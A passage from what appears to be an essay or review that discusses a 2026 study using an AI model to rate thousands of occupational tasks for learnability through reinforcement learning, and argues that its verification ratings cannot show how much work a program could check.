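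Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) come closest to an estimate for the whole economy in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* They had Gemini 3.8 Flash rate 17,893 tasks from a database of American occupations for how easily a model could learn them through reinforcement learning. Gemini classified 43.9% of the tasks as physical work, which scored zero, and rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as how easily software could simulate the setting. Verification was one of the two lowest-rated features, which fits the idea that checking limits what models can learn.

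These ratings can't show how much work a program could check, because the verification scale also counts methods that use judges and rubrics. The overall index averages all eight features and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100, so a task rated 1 for verification and 8 for everything else would score 68, well above the average of 56.1 for computer and mathematical occupations. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that two other models ranked the occupations almost identically, but that shows only that the models agree, and nobody tried to build a checker for the tasks.
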